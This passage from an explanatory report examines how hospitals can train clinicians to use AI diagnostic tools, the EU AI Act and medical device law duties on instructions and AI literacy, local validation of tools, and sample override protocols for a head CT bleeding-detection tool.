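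Physicians may underuse chatbots too. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test why they scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

The Swedish mammography trial MASAI shows how much AI can help when it works well. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Sánchez reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

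In an earlier analysis of the same trial, published in 2025, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI, which makes it less likely that the tool found some cancers while causing readers to miss others. Nobody yet knows whether AI-supported reading reduces deaths or leads to more treatment of harmless cancers.

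If radiologists had routinely dismissed what the AI showed them, much of the gain in the trial would probably have disappeared, although the trial did not test distrust directly. A training programme that presents only AI failures could therefore deprive patients of some of the benefit of AI, even if it prevents some errors.

Distrust is sometimes correct, however. Sánchez cites an evaluation of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals had already installed. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model identified only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. A nurse who doubts most of those alerts is not under-relying on the model. How much staff should trust a product depends on its results in their hospital, so someone needs to give them those results.

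### Skills without the software

Clinicians can override a wrong AI output only if they can still do the task themselves. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious growths on the video. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which the AI raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

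Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after AI became routine there. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards.

The drop of six percentage points may reflect a loss of skill or vigilance, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients may also have changed. For instance, if doctors tended to use AI for patients at higher risk, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for other recorded factors did not remove the difference, but it can't account for unrecorded ones. Three months is too short to show whether the decline lasts.

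Even so, the finding is a reason to check how well staff work without the tool. Hospital systems go down, and a radiologist who overrides the head CT tool relies entirely on their own reading. Sánchez proposes regular audits of unassisted performance, but acknowledges that nobody knows how often to run them or how large a decline they could detect.

### Physicians who had taken an AI course

The most direct evidence about trained clinicians comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Flawed advice from ChatGPT-4o lowered the physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores by 14 percentage points. Their 20-hour training course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts, and critical evaluation. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences'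 *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, required hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content.

The physicians had 75 minutes for the six written cases and could also use ordinary reference material. One group received advice that contained errors on three of the cases. According to the registry, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

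The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, including the three on which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the three with flawed advice was about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group given unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group given some flawed advice.

Because everyone had taken the course, the result can't show how much it helped. Suppose researchers repeated the trial with untrained physicians. The conclusion would depend entirely on how much accuracy those physicians lost:

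| Loss among untrained physicians | What it would suggest about the course |
|---|---|
| 25 points | It prevented nearly half of the harm |
| 14 points | It made no difference |
| 8 points | It may have made physicians trust the chatbot too much |

All three possibilities fit the published result. To distinguish between them, a trial would need to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give some in each group sound advice and others flawed advice. The researchers would also need to compare the trained and untrained physicians' scores with sound advice, because a course could reduce errors from bad advice by making physicians reject all advice. The trial in Pakistan also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

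Other trials also leave the effect of training unclear. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 licensed physicians, all with AI training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models may help physicians more when combined with AI-literacy training. But a study that introduces the tool and the training together can't separate their effects.

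*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* examined whether hospital nurses at one Romanian centre followed the correct procedure when they used software that warns of a patient's deterioration. Nurses with earlier training in AI governance were more likely to do so than those without it. The link weakened once the researchers adjusted for the nurses' knowledge of AI law, and it was no longer statistically significant after they weighted the data.

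The training may still have been useful. If training works by improving knowledge, adjusting for knowledge removes part of its effect. But the researchers observed the nurses at a single point in time, so they could not tell whether training improved practice or whether more careful nurses had sought out training. Following a procedure is also different from recognising a wrong alert.

There is somewhat better evidence that clinical experience protects people. The very experienced radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment lost much less accuracy than the beginners. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, a higher level of medical training was associated with far lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was too small for a precise estimate, and an AI course cannot replace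 years of reading scans. A hospital can still use this evidence when planning rotas, for example by not leaving its least experienced doctor alone with the tool at night.

### Is training a weak safeguard?

Some people argue that hospitals should focus on better design, better staffing and more time instead of training. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, concluded from the trial in Pakistan that "the solution isn't better education" but better system design. Some of the argument's premises have stronger evidence than others.

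The trial provides good evidence that trained clinicians still follow wrong advice when they work through written cases with a chatbot. Patel's conclusion goes further than this result, because physicians can still make some errors after a course that has prevented many others.

The next premise is that knowing about automation bias offers little protection because people can't feel it happening. Pesapane argues this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasting the bias with fatigue, which people notice. The small changes in gaze among British readers fit this view. So do the results of *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, where clinicians tended to be more confident with AI support, but their confidence did not match the system's accuracy.

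This premise is a good reason not to rely on a lecture warning staff about bias. It is a weaker objection to training them in habits they can follow whether or not they feel biased. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, wants residents to form their own reading before they open the AI output and to notice when they are reading faster than usual. These habits are sensible, but Sánchez points out that nobody has yet evaluated how such practices affect diagnostic performance.

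The registry entry for the trial in Pakistan lists time pressure, financial incentives that favour speed, and fatigue during long shifts as factors that can worsen automation bias. This is plausible, but the trial gave every physician the same 75 minutes, so it did not measure the effect of time pressure. A training course does not change these working conditions. An emergency physician who knows that a missing mark does not rule out a problem still needs a radiologist to answer the telephone and enough time to wait for the reading.

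The final premise is that good design works in every case, whether or not staff remember their training, and the best evidence for this comes from a second randomised trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. The design partly resembled the earlier trial's, but this time everyone received the set with errors, and one group also received prompts about how far to trust the advice.

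The prompts told physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and rated the accuracy of the advice on each case with a number and a coloured traffic light. Each number was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the prompts scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the gain could be small or substantial.

Vendors and hospitals have other options. Taib's team recommends that vendors reduce the number of cancers their tools miss without adding so many marks that reading slows down. Their readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Rajpurkar and Topol propose giving AI and radiologists separate tasks, partly to avoid both automation bias and automation neglect (*Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, Radiology Business).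 Hospitals can also require a second look before staff accept or reject certain outputs.

But design features can fail too. In Jabbour's experiment, explanations did not protect clinicians from being misled by biased models. A traffic light could make matters worse if it turned green beside wrong advice, because a second system would then appear to confirm the mistake. A hospital needs evidence that the particular feature it plans to buy works.

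The main reply to the argument is that these safeguards also need skilled users. Every physician in the traffic-light trial had AI training, so the trial tested the prompts as an addition to training, not as a replacement for it. A physician has to know what a red light means and what to check next. If AI and radiologists split the cases, someone still has to decide which ones the AI can handle and notice when its results get worse. Extra reading time helps most when the reader knows where the tool tends to fail.

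This supports the view of Dennstädt and colleagues that people cannot oversee a system they don't understand, but it doesn't mean every clinician needs the same long course. Nurses who saw one alert at a time could not tell that the sepsis model was performing poorly, and teaching them more about AI would not have changed that. A few people with statistical skills and access to patients' outcomes could have found the problem.

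The evidence is therefore strong enough to reject training as a hospital's only safeguard, but not to rank it below the alternatives. That would require a trial comparing a course against a redesigned screen or an extra radiologist at similar cost. The length of a course also matters, because a 20-hour course for 50 physicians takes 1,000 hours of their time, more than half a working year for one person. Two hours each on the head CT tool's known errors would take 100 hours. Nobody has shown that two hours are enough, but the hospital could use some of the 900 hours saved to give its physicians more time with patients and to check whether the shorter course worked.

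## Joining the provider's knowledge to local workflow training

Before a hospital can run even a two-hour session on the head CT tool's known errors, it has to find out what they are. The provider knows things that nobody at the hospital can work out by looking at the screen: which scans it trained the model on, how the model performed in validation tests, which errors recur and whom it designed the product for.

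The hospital knows things the provider doesn't. Its emergency department may scan many people in their eighties, one building may still have an older scanner, and there may be no radiologist on site after 10 p.m. The hospital also decides where the mark appears and knows whom a nurse should call. A trainer from the provider can explain what a missing mark means, but not how staff in that department should respond to one at 3 a.m.

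Dennstädt and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid approach, in which the provider supplies knowledge of the system and the hospital adds training on its own workflows and override rules. Their guide is a synthesis by a panel of specialists in oncology, AI research, health informatics, medical law and AI implementation, who worked through the Act and existing guidance and produced ten steps for hospitals. No trial supports the hybrid model over training by the provider or the hospital alone.

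The argument for joint training is that the provider and the hospital each have information the other lacks. That is a good reason to use both kinds, but the provider doesn't have to be present. A radiologist at the hospital can teach from the provider's documents if those documents are good enough.

### What the instructions for use must contain

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to put much of its knowledge in writing. A high-risk system must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, sets the minimum contents:

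| Required content | What a trainer can take from it for the head CT tool |
|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Whom to contact about a suspected fault |
| Intended purpose | Whether the tool only reorders the queue or has another approved use |
| Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | Sensitivity, specificity and the kinds of scan on which they fall |
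| Circumstances that may create risks, including foreseeable misuse | The danger of treating a missing mark as an all-clear |
| Features that help to explain the output, where applicable | Whether the radiologist can see which area raised the score |
| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Results for older patients |
| Input requirements, or relevant information about the training and test data, when appropriate | Suitable scanners and protocols; where the training scans came from |
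| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | The meaning of a mark, a missing mark and an error message |
| Changes the provider planned at the first conformity assessment | How later versions may behave differently |
| Human oversight measures | How to hide a mark or stop the tool |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | What IT staff must check, and how often |
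| How to collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant | How to find out what the tool did with last night's scans |

Some of these entries are required only under conditions such as "when appropriate", so a provider could leave out its results for patients over 80 and argue that including them was not appropriate. Article 13 also doesn't require the provider to supply teaching cases or send a trainer.

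The commentary *The AI Act* argues that Article 4 obliges providers to facilitate adequate knowledge among their users. This reads the article broadly, because a hospital's nurses do not work on the provider's behalf. The commentary also notes that providers often organise user training anyway. A hospital that wants a trainer, subgroup results or examples of errors should ask for them before signing the contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

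### What medical device law already requires

Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires medical device manufacturers to control risks in a set order. They must first eliminate or reduce a risk through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms where appropriate, and finally provide warnings and user training. They must also inform users of any remaining risks.

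A related rule covers use error, which includes mistakes in operating a device or reading its output. The manufacturer must reduce risks from the device's ergonomics and the place where people use it, and must consider users' knowledge, experience and training.

Suppose the head CT tool shows the same blank space when it finds no bleeding and when it fails to process a scan. The hospital should teach staff about this, but also report it to the provider as a design fault, because an error message in the tool would be a better solution than a warning on a training slide.

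The European Union (2017) requires manufacturers to state in the instructions for use the intended patients and users, the device's performance and any special training or qualifications that users need. Intended users must be able to understand the instructions readily. If the head CT tool's instructions name only radiologists as users, the hospital should either hide the tool's marks from emergency physicians or, before training those physicians to use the marks, ask the provider whether that use is allowed.

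These duties fall on the manufacturer, which for this tool is the provider. The rules apply at different times:

| Rule | Does it apply to the head CT tool now? |
|---|---|
| Device law on instructions, user training and use error | Yes, with transitional rules for some older devices |
| Article 4 on AI literacy | Yes |
| Article 13 on instructions for use | No; from 2 August 2028, or 2 December 2027 if the tool falls under Annex III |

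The delay affects only Chapter III of the Act, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The literacy duty is in Chapter I, so hospitals can't postpone it until the new instructions arrive. Dennstädt and colleagues wrote before the amendment, so the August 2026 deadline they give for the high-risk duties is out of date.

Some tools will stay exempt from Article 13 for longer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Omnibus, sets the cut-off for existing systems at the date when the high-risk duties begin. A model counts as existing if its first unit reached the EU market before that date. If its design doesn't change significantly, the provider can keep selling it without meeting Article 13, so a private clinic could install a tool in 2029 and receive only the instructions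 that device law requires.

The Commission's power to limit AI Act requirements also covers Article 13, but a hospital can already use the Article 13 list as a purchasing checklist. The provider may not need separate documents for this. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that official guidance encourages manufacturers to add the AI Act's extra risk-management requirements to their existing device documentation.

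### Obtaining the documents and testing the tool

Dennstädt and colleagues illustrate their steps with BreastCancer-AI, a hypothetical system that an oncology centre buys for its tumour board, the meeting where specialists discuss each patient's treatment. The system combines imaging, pathology and clinical data to sort patients with advanced breast cancer into risk categories and suggest the best sequence of treatments.

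Before the purchase, the centre's legal and IT leads check the CE mark and make sure the vendor will supply the instructions for use. Articles 11 and 18 require the provider to prepare the full technical file and keep it available for the authorities, although the guide says the provider must also give it to the hospital. A hospital that wants the validation studies should therefore make receiving them a condition of purchase. It can also ask for a model card, which Kotter and colleagues suggest should include the age, gender, ethnicity and other illnesses of the patients in the training data. The hospital can then compare those patients with its own.

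The centre then runs 100 past cases through BreastCancer-AI to check whether its accuracy on local pathology slides and MRI scans matches the vendor's claims. It checks accuracy separately for patients over 80, whom training data often underrepresent. It also confirms that the suggestions reach the tumour board's screen automatically, so nobody has to retype them.

### How much 100 cases can reveal

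A test of this size is good at finding faults that affect many patients. If an error affects a share p of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in a random sample of n cases is:

chance of seeing the error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of cases with the error | Expected number in 100 cases | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 99% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |

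If the head CT tool can't process images from the older scanner, which produces 5% of the hospital's scans, a 100-scan test would almost certainly reveal it. Missed bleeds are much rarer. In a department where 10% of scans show bleeding, a tool with 95% sensitivity misses one bleed in every 200 scans. About 60% of 100-scan tests would include no missed bleed, and staff could conclude that the tool finds every bleed.

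The sample would contain only about ten bleeds. If the tool found nine of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 60% and 98% (a 95% confidence interval). That range includes the sensitivities of both the best and the worst of the three tools that Järlevi and colleagues compared in Stockholm. Results for subgroups would be even less certain. If one bleed in ten is subacute, the sample would contain only one on average. Kotter and colleagues similarly warn that small changes in performance can look like chance until someone analyses a larger dataset.

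The hospital can learn more by choosing cases deliberately. It could test the tool on 100 confirmed bleeds, half of them subacute, and several hundred scans without bleeding. If the tool found 90 of the 100 bleeds, the plausible range for its detection rate would narrow to 83% to 94%. But the share of the tool's marks that were correct in this test would not apply to the ward, because the hospital chose how many bleeds to include. Staff would have to recalculate that share using the real prevalence of bleeds.

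Another option is to run the tool for a few weeks with its marks hidden from clinicians, then compare the marks with the signed reports. In one month, a department that scans 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence would collect about 100 scans with bleeds. A radiologist should review the disagreements, because the signed report may be wrong.

Small hospitals will find this harder and may need to pool their cases. AuntMinnieEurope notes that Europe has no agreed standard for what an audit of a clinical AI tool should include, how often to do one or who is qualified to approve it. Each hospital therefore has to choose its own method and should record its reasons.

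### Turning a gap into a teaching point

The documentation for BreastCancer-AI shows that its developers trained it mainly on North American and European populations, but the oncology centre also treats many patients of Asian or African descent. The centre can't change the model, so it records the risk and covers it in compulsory training. It tells clinicians to scrutinise the model's output more closely for these patients and rely on their professional judgement, and it logs overrides to look for patterns of failure.

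In the guide, the centre finds this gap during a fundamental rights impact assessment. A hospital that is not required to do this assessment should still compare the training data with its own patients.

The instruction is sensible but vague, because a tumour board member could take "extra scrutiny" to mean reading the suggestion twice. A clearer instruction would require the board to agree on a treatment before anyone opens the suggestion, or require one member to check the suggestion against the clinical guideline.

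A gap in the training data also means only that performance may be worse. The Siemens prototype that Tombach and colleagues tested did well in Würzburg without German training data. If BreastCancer-AI works equally well for patients of Asian or African descent, needless distrust could deprive them of good suggestions. The centre should test it on past cases from these groups and revise the instruction if the results justify it.

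Some gaps should not become teaching points until the hospital has tried to remove them. Device law's order of priority binds only manufacturers, but hospitals can usefully follow it too. For the head CT tool, the list of gaps might look like this:

| Provider's information | What the hospital finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is for adults only | The department also scans children | IT staff stop the tool from processing children's scans; clinicians learn that these scans never carry a mark |
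| The tool needs thin image slices | The older scanner sends thick slices by default | Radiology changes the default; radiographers learn to check it |
| The mark is only for ordering the queue | The emergency screen labels unmarked scans "AI negative" | IT staff change the label to "awaiting radiologist"; physicians learn why |
| Sensitivity is lower for older bleeds | Many patients arrive days or weeks after a fall | The hospital can't change the model, so it teaches a rule |

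In a hypothetical example based on the last row, the provider allows emergency physicians to see the marks. The instructions contain the line "Sensitivity is reduced for subacute and chronic haemorrhage". Few physicians would do anything differently after reading it. The radiologist who leads the training asks the provider for the underlying numbers and receives figures close to those of Chavoshi and colleagues, 87% for acute bleeds and 69% for subacute ones. The radiologist then runs 50 of the hospital's own subacute bleeds through the tool. It marks 34 of them, or 68%, so the weakness appears locally too.

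The teaching point is that the tool misses about one in three bleeds of this age. The hospital then adds what it knows about its patients and its nights. Older people often arrive confused some time after a fall, sometimes without remembering it, and after 10 p.m. only the on-call radiologist can read the scan. The resulting rule for the ward could be:

> If a patient is newly confused or drowsy and may have hit their head in recent weeks, do not send them home just because the scan has no mark. Ring the on-call radiologist on the number beside the screen, and keep the patient until the radiologist has read the scan.

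Emergency physicians and radiologists should agree on the wording of the rule, including which symptoms it covers. The on-call radiologists also need to know about it, because they will receive more calls.

### Training before launch

The oncology centre trains all its staff before BreastCancer-AI goes live. The training uses the vendor's materials and adds the risk for patients of Asian or African descent and the local instructions. Staff also practise on the vendor's test cases, which include successes and known failures. For the head CT tool, the scans it got wrong in the local test would also be useful practice cases, because they come from the hospital's own scanners and patients.

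The launch date should depend on who has completed the training. If the day staff have finished but the night staff have not, the hospital can switch on the marks during the day only. Otherwise the night staff, who have the least help nearby, would start using the marks before finishing their training.

### When the vendor does the teaching

A vendor's trainer may know the product better than anyone at the hospital, but also has an interest in its success. Suppose the trainer shows staff 20 scans that the tool reads correctly. Even if all 20 are genuine, they aren't evidence of the tool's accuracy, because the vendor chose them. The demonstration may also make staff trust the tool too much, as the early run of correct suggestions may have done in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

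Including the vendor is useful because its trainer can demonstrate the controls and explain what each error message means and why known failures occur. A hospital radiologist can then present the local results, including the tool's mistakes. Device law requires the manual to disclose remaining risks, so the radiologist can check the session against it and raise any listed weakness the trainer skips.

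A session of only failures would mislead staff in the other direction. Examples show people what an error looks like but not how often it happens, so the trainer should give the frequency separately.

### An update installed overnight

When BreastCancer-AI's vendor releases a new version, the oncology centre doesn't install it until its technical lead has reviewed the updated documentation and validation report. A hospital may not be able to delay an update this way if the tool runs on the provider's servers. Staff can then find that the tool behaves differently from the version they learned to use, just as the two versions of the Siemens prototype behaved differently from each other.

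EU device law requires medical software to carry a unique identification code, which hospitals can use to notice such changes. If the software has a user interface, the code must appear on an easily accessible screen, such as an "about" page. One part of the code, the device identifier, must change when an update, such as a new or modified algorithm, changes the software's original performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data. Minor revisions, such as bug fixes and security patches, change only the production identifier. IT staff can check the code regularly and alert the training lead when the device identifier changes.

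This check will not catch every change. If the hospital's own IT staff adjust the threshold or move the mark to another screen, the code may stay the same even though clinicians need new instructions.

To find out what to teach, the hospital can run its local test cases through the new version and compare each result with the old version's. If the versions disagree on six of 300 scans, a radiologist can examine those six and use them in a short briefing. The briefing need only cover what has changed, for example that the tool now marks more small bleeds but also more normal scans. The hospital can hide the tool's marks until staff have been briefed. If a security patch is too urgent to delay, the hospital can install it and run the test immediately afterwards.

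Article 13 will require the instructions to describe planned changes and maintenance, including software updates. It doesn't give hospitals a right to advance notice or a right to refuse an update, so they need to put both rights in the contract.

### A chatbot with no clinical instructions

Suppose doctors start using a general-purpose chatbot to summarise referral letters. The provider has given it no medical purpose, so neither device law nor Article 13 requires the provider to supply clinical instructions. The provider may have no accuracy figures for referral letters and no list of the mistakes the chatbot makes with drug names.

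The literacy duty still applies. The hospital has to write its own instructions or forbid the use. A ban is simpler, but staff can open a chatbot on their own phones, so they still need to know why the hospital prohibits it.

If the hospital allows summaries, it can remove the patients' identities from 100 letters and their summaries, compare the two, and teach staff about the errors it finds. A sample of 100 would probably miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 letters, so doctors should still check every dose and allergy against the original, even if the comparison finds no errors. The results may not stay valid for long, because the provider can change the model without telling the hospital.

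The instructions should also state what staff must not do, such as entering patient data into a private account or asking the chatbot to choose a treatment. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that officially turned a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool could therefore have to write the Article 13 instructions itself.

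### An agency doctor's first shift

The hospital's literacy duty extends to an agency doctor who starts work in the emergency department at 9 p.m. The agency may have provided a general AI course, but that course probably did not cover the local rule on older bleeds or the radiologist's telephone number.

Nobody can attend a two-hour session at the start of a night shift. The hospital could instead hide the marks from anyone who has not been briefed, so that the doctor treats every scan as awaiting a radiologist. The radiologist would still see the reordered list, and the patient would keep most of the tool's benefit.

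Alternatively, a colleague could give the doctor a five-minute briefing before switching on the marks. It would cover what a mark means, why a missing mark is not an all-clear, the rule on older bleeds and whom to call. A doctor who has used the same product elsewhere needs this briefing too, because the other hospital may have used a different version or threshold, or shown the marks only after a radiologist had read the scan.

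An agency nurse who never sees the software's marks needs less training, but must still know which changes in a patient are a reason to ring the radiologist, whatever the software shows, and have the number to hand.

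## Override protocols

An override protocol is a hospital's written rules on who may override or stop an AI system, how they do it, what staff record and what happens next. The AI Act will require hospitals to give authority to the people who oversee a system, but it contains no procedure for using that authority, so each hospital has to write its own.

### Five ways to depart from the software

Staff tend to call all of the following acts "overriding", although they need different levels of authority and affect different numbers of patients.

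| Act | What it means | Head CT example | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Give one output no weight and decide on other evidence | The patient moved during the scan, so the radiologist hides the mark and reads the images without it | One patient |
| Override | Decide differently from what the output implies | The radiologist reports no bleeding on a marked scan | One patient |
| Reverse | Undo something the output has already caused | The department calls back a patient it sent home because the scan had no mark | One patient, sometimes others in the queue |
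| Suspend | Decide not to use the tool until someone has checked it | The hospital hides the marks on all scans from the older scanner | Everyone in the chosen group |
| Stop | Halt the software while it is running | IT staff switch the tool off after it marks every scan for an hour | Everyone at once |

A radiologist who disregards a mark may still find bleeding. A log that only compares marks with signed reports will count this as agreement, even though the mark played no part in the decision.

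Stopping a tool is a technical act that should take minutes, while a suspension can last for weeks. A stopped tool may come back on when a server restarts unless the hospital also suspends it. A suspended tool can keep running with its marks hidden, so the hospital can test a repair before anyone relies on the tool again.

A 20-minute pause to check a loose connection does not necessarily trigger the Article 26 duty to suspend a risky system and notify the authority. The protocol should make this clear, or staff may hesitate to ask for a pause.

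### A protocol for the head CT tool

The sample protocol below is for a hospital where one on-call radiologist covers nights and emergency physicians can see the tool's marks. The "AI lead" is a radiologist the hospital has made responsible for the tool. Other hospitals would need different roles and time limits.

| Act | Who may do it | Trigger | Clinical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Anyone who sees the output, for their own decision | Poor images, a processing error or a patient outside the intended purpose | Treat the scan as unread until a radiologist has read it |
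| Override | The radiologist; an emergency physician may keep a patient whose scan has no mark, but may not clear a marked scan | The images or the patient's condition conflict with the output | Look again at the marked area, earlier scans and the reason for the request |
| Reverse | The radiologist for the queue, the treating physician for a discharge or treatment; any member of staff may ask | The patient gets worse, the scan passes its time limit, or a wrong output has already affected care | Assess the patient immediately and read the scan next |
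| Suspend | The radiologist on duty for up to 24 hours, then the AI lead | Five missed bleeds in a week, a fault nobody can explain or a patient harmed by a wrong output | Confirm the errors on the images |
| Stop | The radiologist on duty gives the order and on-call IT staff carry it out | The tool marks everything or nothing, or scans disappear from the list | Stop first, then check that no scan is missing |

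The same acts also need rules on second opinions, records and escalation:

| Act | Second opinion | What staff record | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | None | One reason code | Nobody at the time |
| Override | Only for the disagreements described below | One reason code, plus a sentence if treatment changed | The emergency physician, if the mark was visible to them |
| Reverse | The consultant on call, if the patient has gone home or received treatment | When the output appeared, when staff reversed its effect and what happened in between | The treating physician at once, the AI lead next morning |
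| Suspend | The AI lead, within one working day | The cases that led to the suspension | All users, IT staff and the provider; the authority where the law requires it |
| Stop | None | The time and what the screen showed | The same people and the duty manager |

The emergency physician may act more cautiously than the output suggests without asking anyone, but only a radiologist may clear a marked scan. A single radiologist can also have the tool stopped, even at 3 a.m. Only the AI lead can restart it, and must first run test scans through it.

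The trigger of five missed bleeds is based on the tool's expected error rate. In a department that scans 1,000 patients a month at 10% prevalence, a tool with 95% sensitivity misses about five bleeds a month, or slightly more than one a week. If misses occur at random, a tool performing as expected will miss three or more bleeds in a week about one week in nine, and five or more in a week about once in three years. A small hospital should set a lower trigger, and one with many subacute bleeds may need a higher one.

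When the tool is off, the list returns to the order of arrival, adjusted for the urgency the requesting doctor gave. IT staff remove the marks from all unread scans, because unprocessed scans would look negative beside marked ones. They also compare the number of scans on the list with the number the scanners sent. The emergency department sees a notice that every scan is waiting for a radiologist, and its physicians telephone about the patients who worry them most. A printed copy of the instructions belongs beside the telephone in case the failure also affects the hospital's network.

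### Which disagreements to discuss

If a hospital has a second radiologist settle every disagreement with the software, few of those reviews may change a report. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a systematic review, includes a study in which AI checked 5,965 head scans after radiologists had read them. Their findings on bleeding differed for 372 scans (6%). Reviewing all of these would have changed two reports, or one for every 186 reviews.

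In 59 of the disagreements, the radiologist had found bleeding and the AI had not. The radiologist was right every time, so discussing these cases would have achieved nothing. Both missed bleeds were among the other 313, in which the AI reported bleeding and the radiologist had not.

Even in that direction, discussing every case would be slow. In the earlier emergency department example, the tool wrongly marks 900 of 10,000 scans. A five-minute conversation about each would take 75 hours of each participant's time, while other patients' scans waited.

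The protocol can therefore reserve second opinions for disagreements where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. A radiologist about to clear a marked scan should ask a colleague if:

- the patient is about to go home or receive a drug that makes bleeding worse
- the emergency physician strongly suspected bleeding before seeing the mark
- the radiologist has looked twice and is still unsure.

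The emergency physician should also be able to ask for one if the patient's condition doesn't fit the report. A mark on the falx, the normal membrane that caused most of one tool's false marks in Stockholm, needs only a reason code. If the radiologist finds a bleed that the tool missed, the treating team needs to hear about the bleed immediately, but the tool's error can wait for the monthly review.

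Breast screening offers a model for second opinions. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes the usual arrangement as two independent readings, followed by arbitration if the readers disagree. A colleague giving a second opinion on a head CT should likewise read the scan before hearing what the radiologist and the tool concluded. At night this may mean calling a second radiologist at home. If nobody is available, it is safer to keep the patient under observation and, where treatment allows, repeat the scan.

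### What an override rate hides

A manager may be tempted to judge the protocol by how often staff override the tool. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and every justified override gives the right answer. The errors that remain are the wrong outputs that staff accepted plus the right outputs that they overrode:

errors left = wrong outputs × (1 − share caught) + right outputs × share wrongly overridden

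Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 outputs and 100 are wrong. If staff catch half of the wrong outputs and wrongly override 2% of the right ones, they remove 50 errors and add 18, which leaves 68. If they wrongly override 6%, they add 54 and leave 104, so patients would have been better off with the AI alone. At about 5.6%, staff add as many errors as they remove.

| | Careful staff | Staff who override too freely | Staff who override the wrong cases |
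|---|---|---|---|
| Justified overrides | 50 | 50 | 14 |
| Unjustified overrides | 18 | 54 | 54 |
| Override rate | 6.8% | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Errors left | **68** | **104** | **140** |

The careful staff and those who override the wrong cases have the same override rate, but those who override the wrong cases leave more than twice as many errors. A target for the override rate could therefore reward either group. Overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are justified.

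The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not on a ward. Wrongly dismissing one mark on a real bleed could do more harm than accepting several false marks. The assumption about justified overrides holds for a yes-or-no result, but a doctor who rejects a wrong treatment suggestion may choose another wrong treatment.

Data on how often clinicians override AI in real care are still scarce. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for clots in the lungs at an American health system. The radiologists rejected 16% of the AI's positive results and 3% of its negative ones. The rejection rate for positive results fell from 30% in the first year to 12% in the second. The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Mortality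 was roughly unchanged after the AI was introduced, but it is too crude a measure to show which explanation is correct.

Individual radiologists ranged from rejecting half of the positive results to accepting nearly all of them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also measured how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to see more detail. Those who did this for 8% of alerts agreed with the tool 81% of the time, as did those who did it for 45%. The first group may have been bypassing the tool and the second checking it, a difference that override rates alone would not reveal.

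Follow-up scans did not show clearly whether the radiologist or the AI had been right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a follow-up scan in that period, and they are unlikely to be typical.

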